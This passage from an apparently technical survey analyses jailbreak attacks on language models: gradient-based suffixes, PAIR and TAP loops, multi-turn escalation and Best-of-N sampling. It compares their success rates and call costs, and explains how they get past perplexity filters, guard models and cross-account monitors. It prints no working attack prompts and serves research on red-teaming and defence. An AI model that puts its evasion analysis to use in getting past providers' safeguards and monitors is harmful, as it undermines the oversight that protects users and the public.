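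Lowering the limit helps more. When it was set so that the filter would reject 5% of natural text, PRS struggled to exceed 25% success on Llama 2 7B. Few public services could accept that many false positives. Even the lenient setting is unsuitable for many languages. At that setting, the filter rejected 0.3% of the HarmBench requests in English, but after translation it rejected 29% in German, 69% in Finnish, and none in Chinese or Korean.

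Both GCG and PRS also leave the harmful request in plain words, where a guard model could flag it. Adapted PRS's 82% success rate was measured against one filter and would probably be lower on a service that also had a guard model.

### An attack that needs only probabilities

PRS is a version of an attack that Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion published and that Xu and colleagues call LLM-Adaptive. It is on the border of the white-box category because it can work from token probabilities without gradients, and some commercial interfaces have supplied these probabilities to ordinary customers. Boreiko and colleagues consider GCG the only one of their five attacks that needs white-box access. Xu and colleagues label LLM-Adaptive black-box in their table of methods, with a substitute model for the search, but describe it as gradient-based and white-box in their discussion. *Exploring Jailbreak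 Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) groups attacks that use gradients and attacks that use output scores together as optimisation-based attacks.

The label matters because LLM-Adaptive often represents the whole category. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it succeeded on at least 91% of requests against six of ten models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3, but on at most 5% against the other four, including o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One of those four results, 0% against Qwen2.5-Max on HarmBench, is doubtful because the attack succeeded on 74% of a second set of requests. LLM-Adaptive also used the most tokens of the 13 attacks tested, averaging about 444,000 against Llama 3 8B, six times as many as PAIR.

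GCG is not among those 13 attacks, although the survey lists it. Other recent comparisons also omit it. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, ran seven open-weight models on their own equipment, where gradients would have been available, but compared only plain requests and four kinds of written or encoded prompt. Researchers may leave gradient attacks out because these attacks need a great deal of computation and nobody outside the developer can run them directly on a closed model.

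Most evidence about GCG on newer models therefore comes from separate studies. Tan and colleagues, with GPT-4o as judge, found success rates of 62.6% on Qwen2.5 0.5B, 39.9% on Llama 3.2 1B and 4.0% on GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On harmful coding requests, the rates were 66.1%, 63.4% and 12.3%. They suggest that larger models are harder to attack because the search is more likely to get stuck. Their results can't establish this, because the three models came from different developers, GPT-OSS had different safety training, and a shortened search may have made the largest model seem more resistant. Boreiko and colleagues, however, found that GCG did better on the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 than on the one-billion-parameter version.

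### Conspicuous prompts and unseen searches

The stealth of a white-box attack depends on what the provider can see. The finished prompt may be easy to detect, as an unadapted GCG suffix is for any perplexity filter. The search that produced it may have involved many thousands of trial prompts, but if the attacker ran it on a private copy of a model, the provider received none of them, so rate limits and account reviews can't help until the attacker sends the finished prompt.

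In the earlier example of a detector that flags 5% of an attacker's prompts, sending one finished prompt instead of 80 cuts the chance of a flag from 98% to 5%. However, the chance of a flag could be close to 100% for a single unadapted GCG prompt. An account-level detector can therefore miss an attack that a prompt-level detector flags.

Another weakness of a suffix that works on many requests is that a provider that has seen it can block every later use with a simple text match. Developers can also train the next model to resist it. Boreiko and colleagues therefore expect ready-made templates and suffixes to be short-lived.

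An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately may face no detector at all. Peláez-González and colleagues point out that users with white-box access control both the model's weights and the code that runs it. Guard models, probes and filters operate only if that code includes them, and an attacker has no reason to include them. Unusual text then carries no risk of detection. The model's own refusals are the only remaining defence, and the attack's undetected success rate equals its attack success rate.

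### What a prompt loses in transfer

An attacker targeting a closed model has to search for a prompt on a different model and hope it transfers. Zou and colleagues tested this by finding suffixes on Vicuna and a related open model, then trying them with 388 harmful requests on five commercial models of the time.

| Target model | Request alone | Better of two Vicuna suffixes | At least one of four suffixes works |
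|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 31.7% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

(Their text gives 53.6% for GPT-4 in place of the 46.9% in their table.)

A suffix that works on nearly every request with Vicuna works about a third as often on the GPT models and almost never on the Claude models. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which Zou and colleagues suggest as a reason the suffix works better on GPT. Trying several suffixes recovers much of the lost success, but it requires more calls to the target model and gives the provider more chances to notice the attack.

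A longer search can make a suffix less effective on models that weren't used to find it. In one run, success on other models rose during the first half of the search and then declined, even as the suffix kept improving on the models used in the search. It had begun to exploit peculiarities of those models that the others did not share.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the causes inside the models. They began with the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. A model is more likely to refuse when its activations are moved along this direction, and less likely when they are moved the opposite way. They generated 10,000 suffixes with GCG for each of four models and measured how each suffix shifted the activations.

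Requests that activated the refusal direction only weakly were easier to jailbreak with a suffix made for another request. Suffixes that pushed activations strongly away from refusal transferred best. Shifts in other directions mattered less, and how much they mattered varied by model. Suffixes were only slightly more likely to transfer between requests with similar meanings. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

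Suffixes also transferred better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen2.5 than in the other direction. Llama 3.2 was the harder of the two to jailbreak, so a strong open-weight model may be useful for developing attacks on weaker ones. An attack's success on a weak model is little evidence that it will work on a strong one.

Other results are less favourable to the attacker. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found that attacks transferred inconsistently among 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. Models trained on preferences between answers were extremely hard to jailbreak even when the search ran directly on them, whereas models trained only to imitate example answers were highly vulnerable. Among the 13 attacks that Xu and colleagues compared, LLM-Adaptive had the highest average success after transfer, at 43.4%. On average, it kept a little under half the success rate it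 had on the model used to create the prompts.

Giving attack prompts more ordinary wording does not necessarily make them transfer less well to other models. Boreiko and colleagues used PRS and GCG to create prompts on Llama 2 7B, then sent them to three GPT models and three large open-weight models. Success rates stayed high on most of these targets even when the prompts had to meet stricter perplexity limits. An attacker who searches privately can therefore prepare for a perplexity filter before sending anything, but can't learn how a closed service's guard models and probes will respond until they send the first prompt.

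## Iterative attacks: revising a prompt after each answer

An attacker without a private copy of the target model has to learn from the service's answers. Iterative attacks automate this by using refusals and partial answers to guide the search, as white-box attacks use gradients, so the provider can observe most of the search.

### The loop in PAIR and TAP

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge scores the answer. If the judge finds no jailbreak, the attacker model uses the answer and the score to revise the prompt. The loop ends at the first success or when the budget runs out. The attacker model keeps a record of every failed attempt, but the target gets each prompt in a new chat.

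PAIR made up to 90 calls per request across several parallel loops, and got harmful answers from Vicuna on 88% of 100 requests, from Gemini Pro on 73% and from GPT-4 on 48%. Its success rate was at most 4% on Llama 2 and two early Claude models. Successful searches on Vicuna took ten calls on average, compared with about 256,000 for GCG, though GCG's calls go to the attacker's own copy of a model.

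Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks* (TAP), turned PAIR's single chain into a tree. In each round, the attacker model branches every surviving prompt into several revisions, and an evaluator model prunes them twice. Before the target receives anything, the evaluator discards revisions that have drifted from the original request. After the target answers, the evaluator scores the answers, and only the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. The following results are for 50 requests to GPT-4 Turbo.

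| Version of TAP | Success rate | Average calls per request |
|---|---|---|
| Branching and pruning | 84% | 22.5 |
| Branching, off-topic prompts kept | 72% | 55.4 |
| Pruning, no branching | 48% | 33.1 |

The last version was run 40 times per request to compensate for the missing branches, and any success counted. Branching seems to provide most of the gain in success, while discarding off-topic prompts mainly reduces the number of calls. Discarding them may also raise the success rate a little, since they can otherwise crowd out useful prompts, but the 12-point gap between the first two rows is only six requests. PAIR reached 44% in the same test with 47.1 calls. For a defender, the reduction in calls matters as much as the success rate, because the provider never receives the prompts that TAP discards beforehand.

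### What feedback adds

There is only weak evidence for the assumption behind iterative attacks, that a revised prompt is more likely to succeed than a fresh one. Chao and colleagues found that PAIR was most likely to succeed on its first or second try, with diminishing returns after that. Very long loops did worse because the attacker model began to repeat itself.

Current models show the same pattern. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) ran TAP with 7,826 harmful requests against three Anthropic models. TAP succeeded on 8.5% of requests with Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% with Claude Fable 5 and 8.8% with Fable 5.1, usually within one or two rounds of revision. A single persuasive rewording, sent without feedback, succeeded on 3.0%, 0.4% and 7.6%, respectively. But TAP also made more attempts per request, so the difference can't be attributed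 to feedback alone.

The success rate per round would fall even if every revision helped, because the easiest requests succeed first and leave the hard ones for later rounds. Finding most successes in the early rounds therefore doesn't prove that feedback is useless. A fairer test compares a series of revisions with the same number of fresh attempts.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports such a test on 100 harmful requests. An attacker model had ten turns per request, and after each one it learned whether it had got past the monitor and whether the target had given a harmful answer. The whole procedure ran 20 times for each request. If M of N first turns succeeded, then T independent first turns would produce at least one success with an estimated probability of

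1 − (1 − M/N)^T

For a request on which 4 of 20 first turns succeeded, the formula gives about an 89% chance that at least one of ten independent tries would succeed. Overall, repeating the first turn did better than the full iterative procedure. The formula tends to underestimate repetition, since a request with no successes in 20 first turns gets an estimate of zero even though its true chance may be slightly higher. However, these were initial experiments with one attack framework, and a better attacker model might use the same feedback more effectively.

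The loop also depends on its judge, because a judge that wrongly reports a success ends the search with a useless answer. Franco had five other models recheck every reported success and required at least four to agree. They confirmed only 15.5% of PAIR's reported successes on Opus 4.8, which lowered its measured success rate from about 49% to 7.7%. Some of the searches that ended on a false success might have found a real jailbreak if they had continued.

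### When refusals carry no information

Feedback can guide a revision only if different prompts get different answers. A partial answer, or a refusal that explains its reasons, gives the attacker model information it can use to revise the prompt. If the target returns the same short refusal every time, every prompt gets the lowest score, and TAP can only choose arbitrarily which ones to keep.

In information theory, a yes-or-no outcome carries at most one bit, and it carries a full bit when both results are equally likely. If one prompt in 100 gets through, each outcome carries about 0.08 bits on average, and if none can get through, it carries no information.

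Fable 5's lower attack success rate under TAP seems to come largely from withholding replies. According to Franco, Fable 5 replied to 56% of attempts, while Opus 4.8 replied to 91%. Among the prompts each model answered, TAP's success rates were similar, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8.

An attacker who can send thousands of queries can get past a filter by learning only whether it allowed or blocked each one. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, adapted PAIR to use only this one-bit signal. With up to 9,600 queries per request, the adapted attack got past the filter on 80% of 35 requests. An attack counted as successful if the filter let through a prompt containing the harmful request. No target model had to answer the prompt, so the figure is not an ASR in the usual sense.

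### Why results vary between runs

Two runs of an iterative attack on the same request can end differently. The attacker model generates prompts with some randomness, and each revision builds on the previous one, so small early differences can grow. The judge's errors and randomness in the target's answers add to the variation. Chao and colleagues report success rates on Vicuna of 88% in one table and 93% in another for what appears to be the same set-up.

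Xu and colleagues tried to measure this variation by using each attack to generate ten prompts for each of 12 harmful questions from six categories. Their stability score, which is lower for more stable attacks, averaged 0.31 for PAIR and 0.03 for LLM-Adaptive, the attack guided by token probabilities. Only ReNeLLM was less stable than PAIR, with a score of 0.44.

They define the score as the standard deviation of an attack's success rates across questions. The scores they list for individual questions fit a different calculation, the spread of ten yes-or-no outcomes on a single question:

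√(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of the ten prompts that succeeded. This gives 0.5 if five prompts succeed, 0.3 if one or nine do, and 0 if all or none do. The two calculations can disagree completely. An attack that succeeded with exactly half its prompts on every question would score a perfect 0 by the definition and the worst possible 0.5 by the formula.

Under the formula, the scores mean that PAIR had mixed results on nine of the 12 questions and LLM-Adaptive on one. The result of a single PAIR run on a request therefore poorly predicts the result of the next run. An attack that always fails is also perfectly stable, so the scores do not show that LLM-Adaptive is more effective. DrAttack, for example, succeeded on only about 26% of requests across ten models, but its stability score of 0.12 is better than PAIR's.

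Xu and colleagues attribute PAIR's instability to undirected changes in its prompts, and LLM-Adaptive's consistency to its nearly deterministic way of building prompts. This is plausible because they set their target models to generate text with little randomness, so the attacker model is the most likely source of variation. They did not test the explanation separately.

Averages over many requests vary much less. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, ran PAIR five times on 50 hazardous biology questions, with 12 calls per question, and measured how many the target answered correctly. The margins of error were 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points across seven models. If single questions varied as much as they did for Xu and colleagues, the standard error would be about 2.3 points, so the two sets of results are consistent. PAIR raised the share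 of correct answers from 1.3% to 13.3% on GPT-5 and from 31.3% to 46.0% on o3.

### Separate chats and escalating conversations

PAIR and TAP send each revision in a separate chat. Multi-turn attacks continue one conversation, using the target's earlier answers as context for the next message. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden subject in small steps. ActorBreaker also works towards its goal over several turns.

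In tests by Xu and colleagues on ten models, ActorBreaker had an average success rate of 61%, compared with 50% for PAIR, and its success rate varied less between models than those of most attacks. They suggest that safety training consists mainly of short, single-turn exchanges, so a long conversation is less like what the model saw in that training.

Some multi-turn attacks also benefit from repeated tries. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compared a budget of up to 50 interactions with a limit of ten and no restarts. Methods differed greatly in how much they relied on the larger budget, and Crescendo was among the least affected by the tighter limit. An attack that still works within ten interactions gives a provider less to detect.

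When an attacker revises a prompt across separate chats, each message contains the whole request in some disguise. The messages usually read naturally, and a perplexity filter lowered PAIR's success on Vicuna only from 88% to 81%. The series of messages is more distinctive than any single one, because the attacker keeps sending requests with the same aim after the target has refused them. TAP made an average of 22.5 calls to GPT-4 Turbo, and almost all of them failed, because the search stops once it succeeds.

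An escalating conversation may contain no refusals and perhaps no message that states the whole request. The last message might only ask for more detail about a step in the previous answer, so a detector that reads this message alone has nothing to flag. A detector that also reads the target's answer may recognise harmful content, but a technical fragment can look harmless without the earlier turns.

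### Detecting escalation within a conversation

Giving a detector all the user's messages so far, instead of each message alone, mainly reduced false alarms in one test. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares the two methods on 142 attacks and 82 harmless conversations, counting a conversation as flagged if any turn triggers the detector. Reading each message alone, the detector missed 6.3% of attacks and wrongly flagged 51% of harmless conversations. Reading all the user's messages so far, it missed 4.2% and wrongly flagged 22%. It therefore caught only three more attacks, while its false alarms fell from 42 to 18. A false-alarm rate of 22% is still far too high for a detector that blocks automatically.

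Additional context can also make a detector worse. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) extends GradSafe, the gradient-based detector, to multi-turn attacks. When the harmless chats were synthetic, a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless chat 98% of the time. With real chats from WildChat, this fell to 76%. A threshold chosen on the synthetic chats wrongly flagged more than 90% of the real ones. GradSafe worked better on single turns than on longer stretches of conversation, perhaps because its developers built it for single prompts.

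Detectors calibrated on a benchmark can also wrongly flag ordinary conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) sets several detectors to catch 90% of attacks on its own benchmark, then runs them on about 1,000 harmless conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats. One detector flagged 11.6% of them, or 20% when its threshold was set on a paraphrased version of the benchmark. Two others flagged none, but their 90% detection rate comes from the benchmark and may not hold for attacks that more closely resemble ordinary chats.

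Another approach adds up the apparent harmfulness of successive messages and raises an alarm when the total climbs. In the audit *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a monitor of this kind flagged a smaller share of successful jailbreaks (306 of 2,526, or 12.1%) than of clean conversations (15.1%). This method relies on an attack's messages becoming measurably more harmful, but a series of polite requests may show no such increase.

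Harmless conversations can also escalate, such as when a chemistry student asks increasingly specific questions for an hour. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) therefore includes harmless conversations in its benchmark of 14,038 conversations that resemble attacks in their length, topic shifts and growing complexity. Without them, a detector that only flags long, increasingly technical chats could appear accurate.

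*Conf-Guard* (2026) defines the false refusal rate as the share of harmless conversations that a guardrail halts. This share can be much higher than the false positive rate per message, because false alarms add up over a conversation as they do over an account's history.

### Linking requests across chats and accounts

A detector that reads whole conversations misses PAIR's series of prompts because each revision starts a new conversation. To find the series, a provider has to link separate conversations. The simplest way is to match account names, but this fails if the attacker uses several accounts.

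Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe a monitor they built to find cyberattacks divided among many accounts. It groups requests from all accounts by meaning as they arrive and, when a group looks suspicious enough, has a language model read examples from it together. It caught these attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. During two months of attempts to defeat it, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt across accounts.

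Sabolić and colleagues tested a monitor of this design against iterative jailbreaks. PAIR's success rate fell from 80% to 9%, or from 28 successful requests to about three. The success rate of a second attack, designed for attackers who learn only whether a filter blocked the query, fell from 77% to zero. Once the monitor had marked a group as harmful, it blocked every further query in that group, so the search no longer received useful feedback. These attacks were not adapted to the monitor, and Sabolić and colleagues show that adaptive attacks can still succeed against it.

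They ran these attacks without any harmless traffic, and its absence makes related requests easier to find. On a real service, many innocent people ask about the same subjects, and blocking a group can block them too. Tests by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues did include simulated harmless traffic, and the monitor's advantage shrank as that traffic grew very large.

False positives are also a problem in detecting model extraction, where attackers try to copy a model by sending it many queries from different accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) advises providers to expect about twice as many false alarms as their chosen threshold implies, even after calibration on past traffic. Ordinary use changes over time, so a threshold that worked in one period may not work in the next.

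Grouping by meaning also works best when the requests share an openly harmful aim. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts produced activations in Llama 3 8B similar to those of plainly harmful questions. When they split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, most parts resembled harmless questions instead. *Magnet* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about tasks spread over several sessions, where no single session reveals the goal. It proposes tracking what a user has gradually enabled the model to produce, rather than looking for harmful intent in each session.

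Research on detecting these series is recent and relies mostly on benchmarks and simulated traffic, so it is unclear how strict a provider could be in practice. A monitor also needs several related requests before it can recognise a series, and Franco found that successful attacks on current models usually needed only one or two rounds of revision. An attacker who wants a single answer may therefore get it before the monitor can detect the series, while one working through a long list of questions leaves more evidence with each failed attempt.

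## Parallel attacks: many independent attempts

An attack is parallel if the wording of each attempt doesn't depend on the target's answers to the others, even if the attempts run one after another. For example, a script that sends 100 variants of a request over a week is parallel, because the variants would be the same whatever the target answered. It is still parallel if it stops at the first success. PAIR can run 30 searches at once, but each search is iterative.

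### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so if the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give an example in which each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), even after 90 failures. The chance of at least one success is about 60% with 90 attempts and about 84% with 180. A similar calculation in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives 98% with 392 attempts.

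The formula assumes that p is the same for every attempt. If a provider suspends the account after 20 refusals, later attempts cannot succeed. The formula also requires some randomness in the model's answers. The temperature setting controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a temperature of 0, it nearly always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt usually gets the same answer and repeating it achieves little.

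The same arithmetic applies to a judge's mistakes. If a judge mistakes 1% of harmless answers for successful jailbreaks, and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will still appear to succeed on 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N is the simplest parallel attack. It sends up to N random variations of a harmful request and doesn't need a second model to write them.

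Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested many variations of each of 159 HarmBench requests and checked every apparent success by hand. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asking once without variation succeeded for 0.6% of requests, trying 100 variations succeeded for 41%, and trying 10,000 succeeded for 78%. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, success rose from 0% with a single plain request to 50% with 10,000 variations. The same number of variations succeeded for 89% of requests on GPT-4o.

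Some of this success comes from repetition alone. Hughes and colleagues tested this by sending each request 500 times unaltered, a baseline that any attack making many calls should beat. With the same number of calls, Best-of-N's success rate was about 3.5 times that of plain repetition on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 22 times on GPT-4o. At a temperature of 0, plain repetition raised the success rate very little.

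When successful prompts were sent again, only about 20% of the new answers were harmful. That rate is still far higher than a plain request achieves, so some variations do work better than others, but luck also contributed to many of the successes. A prompt that works 20% of the time has about an 11% chance of being refused ten times in a row, so a few refusals when checking a reported jailbreak don't show that the developer has fixed it.

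### Why the average curve is flatter

The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet don't fit the formula with a single value of p. If p were the same for every request, a success rate of 41% after 100 attempts would imply 99.5% after 1,000, but the measured rate was only 78% after 10,000.

This is because some requests are much harder than others. In the following invented example, half the requests have p = 10% and the other half have p = 0.1%, so the average p is about 5%.

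| Attempts per request | Easy requests broken | Hard requests broken | All requests broken | Formula with the average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

Repeated attempts soon succeed on the easy requests, and the average success rate then rises more slowly because only the hard ones remain. A small test by Nguyen and colleagues shows the same effect. With one answer per request, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of 50 requests to Vicuna. With five answers per request, it succeeded on 66%, compared with the 85% expected if every request had a 32% chance of success on each answer.

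In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed the Best-of-N data request by request. Success on each request rose as the formula predicts, but for most models the average across requests followed a slower curve, a power law. Once most requests have been broken, a power law means that each tenfold increase in attempts divides the remaining failures by roughly the same factor. They prove that the average takes this shape only if enough requests have a p close to zero. Llama 3 8B had no such group of very hard requests, and its average rose faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the Best-of-N attempts were not strictly independent, so the formula fits them only approximately.

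A tester can use the spread of p to predict the effect of a budget too large to test. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p varies across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, the attack success rate is then approximately

1 − C × N^(−α)

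where C and α are constants estimated from a smaller test. The value of α is low when many requests have a p near zero. If α is 0.4, for example, ten times as many attempts leave about 40% of the earlier failures. (Their text associates a small α with rapidly growing risk, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

They used 100 attempts per request to predict success after 1,000, for 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. Their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method was off by 12 points. It applies 1 − (1 − p)^K to each request's observed success rate, p, and so treats any request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that the average is a clean power law and finds that its exponent drifts as N grows.

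Because the curves differ in shape, they can cross. On GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues compared random text variations with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. ADV-LLM did better with one attempt, but the random variations had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the random variations had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

### Breadth against depth

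PAIR combines parallel and iterative search. It runs N separate streams, each of which revises its prompt for up to K steps, so it makes at most N × K calls to the target model. More streams give the search more starting points, while longer streams give it more chances to use feedback. By default, Chao and colleagues use 30 streams of three steps, for a limit of 90 calls. They recommend many short streams for a broad search and fewer, longer ones for tasks that need a lot of refinement.

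If one stream succeeds within its K steps with probability q, then N independent streams produce at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N

Longer streams raise q, but fewer of them fit within the same limit. In an invented example, a stream that has not yet succeeded has a 2% chance at its first step, 3% at its second, 2% at its third and 0.5% at every later step. These figures follow the pattern that Chao and colleagues observed, with most successes coming early. With 90 calls, 90 streams of one step succeed 84% of the time, 30 streams of three steps 88%, and three streams of 30 steps only 46%. A little feedback helps in this example, but after the third step, starting a new stream is better than continuing an old one.

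Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that repeatedly rephrases a request. When they reduced the number of parallel streams from five to one, its success rate on Vicuna fell from 64% to 16%. If five independent streams each had a 16% chance of success, at least one would succeed 58% of the time, so the loss of four streams could explain most of the fall. But using one stream also cut the maximum number of answers from 25 to five, so the test does not show whether one stream of 25 answers would have done as well as five streams of five.

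### Eleven attacks with the same budget

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, compare parallel and iterative attacks under the same limit on calls to the target model. They prefer to measure calls rather than computation because every black-box attack makes calls and anyone running the test can count them, while the computation behind a closed model's answers can only be estimated.

Their protocol, Fair-ASR, allows up to 100 target calls per request and stops at the first success. Every answer counts as a call, including refusals, blocked answers and those generated during an attack's warm-up. The main tests use 200 HarmBench requests and 100 from JailbreakBench, another public set. The five targets are Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, and GPT-4o, all at a temperature of 0. Llama Guard 4 is the judge.

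Three of the 11 attacks are sets of hand-written templates: DeepInception, CipherChat (which encodes the request) and CodeAttack (which presents it as code). Best-of-N is the only attack based purely on random variation. The other seven, including AutoDAN, use an attacker model to write or revise prompts. The attacker model is Qwen2.5 7B in most tests. AutoDAN works here without the target's internal values.

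Speed is measured by the average number of calls to the target model per request, counted up to the first success or set to 100 if the attack never succeeds. The following results are averages over the five targets on HarmBench.

| Attack | Success within 100 calls | Average target calls |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| CodeAttack (8 templates) | 90.7% | – |
| CipherChat (5 templates) | 88.5% | – |
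| Best-of-N | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| TAP | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 65.9% | 48.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 61.7% | 51.2 |
| PAIR | 60.8% | 47.8 |
| GPTFuzzer | 43.7% | 62.4 |
| AutoDAN | 27.7% | 80.4 |
| DeepInception (8 templates) | 24.1% | – |

The template attacks have no average because they run out of templates after five or eight calls. They count as parallel here because the model's answers don't change which template comes next. CodeAttack's eight fixed attempts succeeded more often than 100 calls of any other attack except ReNeLLM.

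The call budget can change which attack looks stronger. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of the 200 requests after five calls and Best-of-N on 43.5%, a difference of 34 requests. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%, or only nine requests. The averages over all five targets, given here for JailbreakBench, are stronger evidence of a reversal.

| Target calls | ReNeLLM | Best-of-N | Rainbow Teaming | TAP | PAIR |
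|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 9.2% | 2.2% | 16.4% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 36.4% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 38.4% | 33.4% | 45.2% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 55.0% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 50 | 98.4% | 68.8% | 65.4% | 65.4% | 47.8% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 71.6% | 54.4% |

Individual targets can differ sharply from these averages. After 100 calls on HarmBench, TAP still led Best-of-N by 85.0% to 54.5% on GPT-4o, but Best-of-N led by 71.0% to 22.5% on GPT-OSS 120B. He et al. suggest that the GPT-OSS models refuse in such uniform language that AutoDAN-Turbo can learn little from their answers. This could also explain why TAP did poorly on GPT-OSS 120B while Best-of-N, which doesn't need feedback, did better.

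Fair-ASR ran PAIR as a single stream of up to 100 steps, which partly explains PAIR's result. Chao and colleagues chose 30 short streams, and had seen performance drop in streams longer than about 50 steps. PAIR's slow progress after the first ten calls is therefore weak evidence against iterative attacks in general. Rainbow Teaming's average on HarmBench also depends heavily on its 0% score against GPT-OSS 120B. With the same attacker model, it reached 47% against that target on JailbreakBench.

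ReNeLLM succeeded on 40% of requests with its first call, compared with 9% for Best-of-N, so its lead can't come from the number of attempts. Because both attacks are parallel, the difference comes mainly from the wording.

The results hold up reasonably well when the requests or the attacker model change. He and colleagues repeatedly resampled the requests for two targets and found that the general shape of the curves persisted, although some attacks were too close to rank at a given budget. Replacing Qwen with Mistral 7B as the attacker model left ReNeLLM's success rate nearly unchanged but raised AutoDAN's average on HarmBench from 27.7% to 49.0%. (Some call counts in the Mistral tests must be wrong. GPTFuzzer broke 3% of JailbreakBench requests on GPT-OSS 120B, so it should have averaged at least 97 calls, but the table gives 61.4.)

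Best-of-N did much worse on newer models. In a separate test with 20 calls per request and GPT-4o as judge, it succeeded on 7% of requests to GPT-5, 2% to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12% to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its average was 7%, compared with about 35% for both TAP and ReNeLLM. Best-of-N gains most when it can make many calls, so these results do not show how it would perform with 100 or 10,000.

### Calls the provider never receives

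An attack can make fewer calls to the target model by doing more work beforehand. Fair-ASR therefore counts calls to the attacker model separately. The figures below show what each attack needed to reach two success rates on Llama 3.1 8B with JailbreakBench requests.

| Attack | Target calls for 60% | Attacker calls for 60% | Target calls for 90% | Attacker calls for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
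| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | Not reached | – |

The target calls here are the budget allowed per request, and the attacker calls are averages. ReNeLLM may rewrite a prompt several times before sending it, so the provider can't observe most of its work. Best-of-N makes no attacker calls and sends every attempt to the target.

ReNeLLM does not always need this much preparation. With Mistral as the attacker model and HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 70B, it reached 60% attack success with one target call and 3.8 attacker calls. PAIR needed seven target calls and nearly the same number of attacker calls. These counts exclude calls to models that filter prompts or judge answers, and Fair-ASR also leaves out token use, prices and the human work of writing templates.

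### The cost in stealth

A single attempt may pass unnoticed, but 100 variations of one forbidden request are much easier for rate limits and account monitoring to catch. At their average rates on HarmBench, Best-of-N would need about 8,500 target calls to work through all 200 requests, and ReNeLLM about 780. The detector in the earlier example, which flags 5% of an attacker's prompts, would have a 19% chance of flagging at least one of ReNeLLM's roughly four calls per request and an 89% chance of flagging at least one of Best-of-N's 43.

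Best-of-N's distorted text and ReNeLLM's readable scenarios would not be equally likely to be flagged. Fair-ASR can't show how large the difference is, because it counts calls and does not measure detection. He and colleagues cite rate limits, abuse detection and account suspensions as reasons to count calls, but they do not test the 11 attacks against any of these defenses. The average number of target calls shows how much material an attack gives a provider to examine, but not how much of it a detector would flag.

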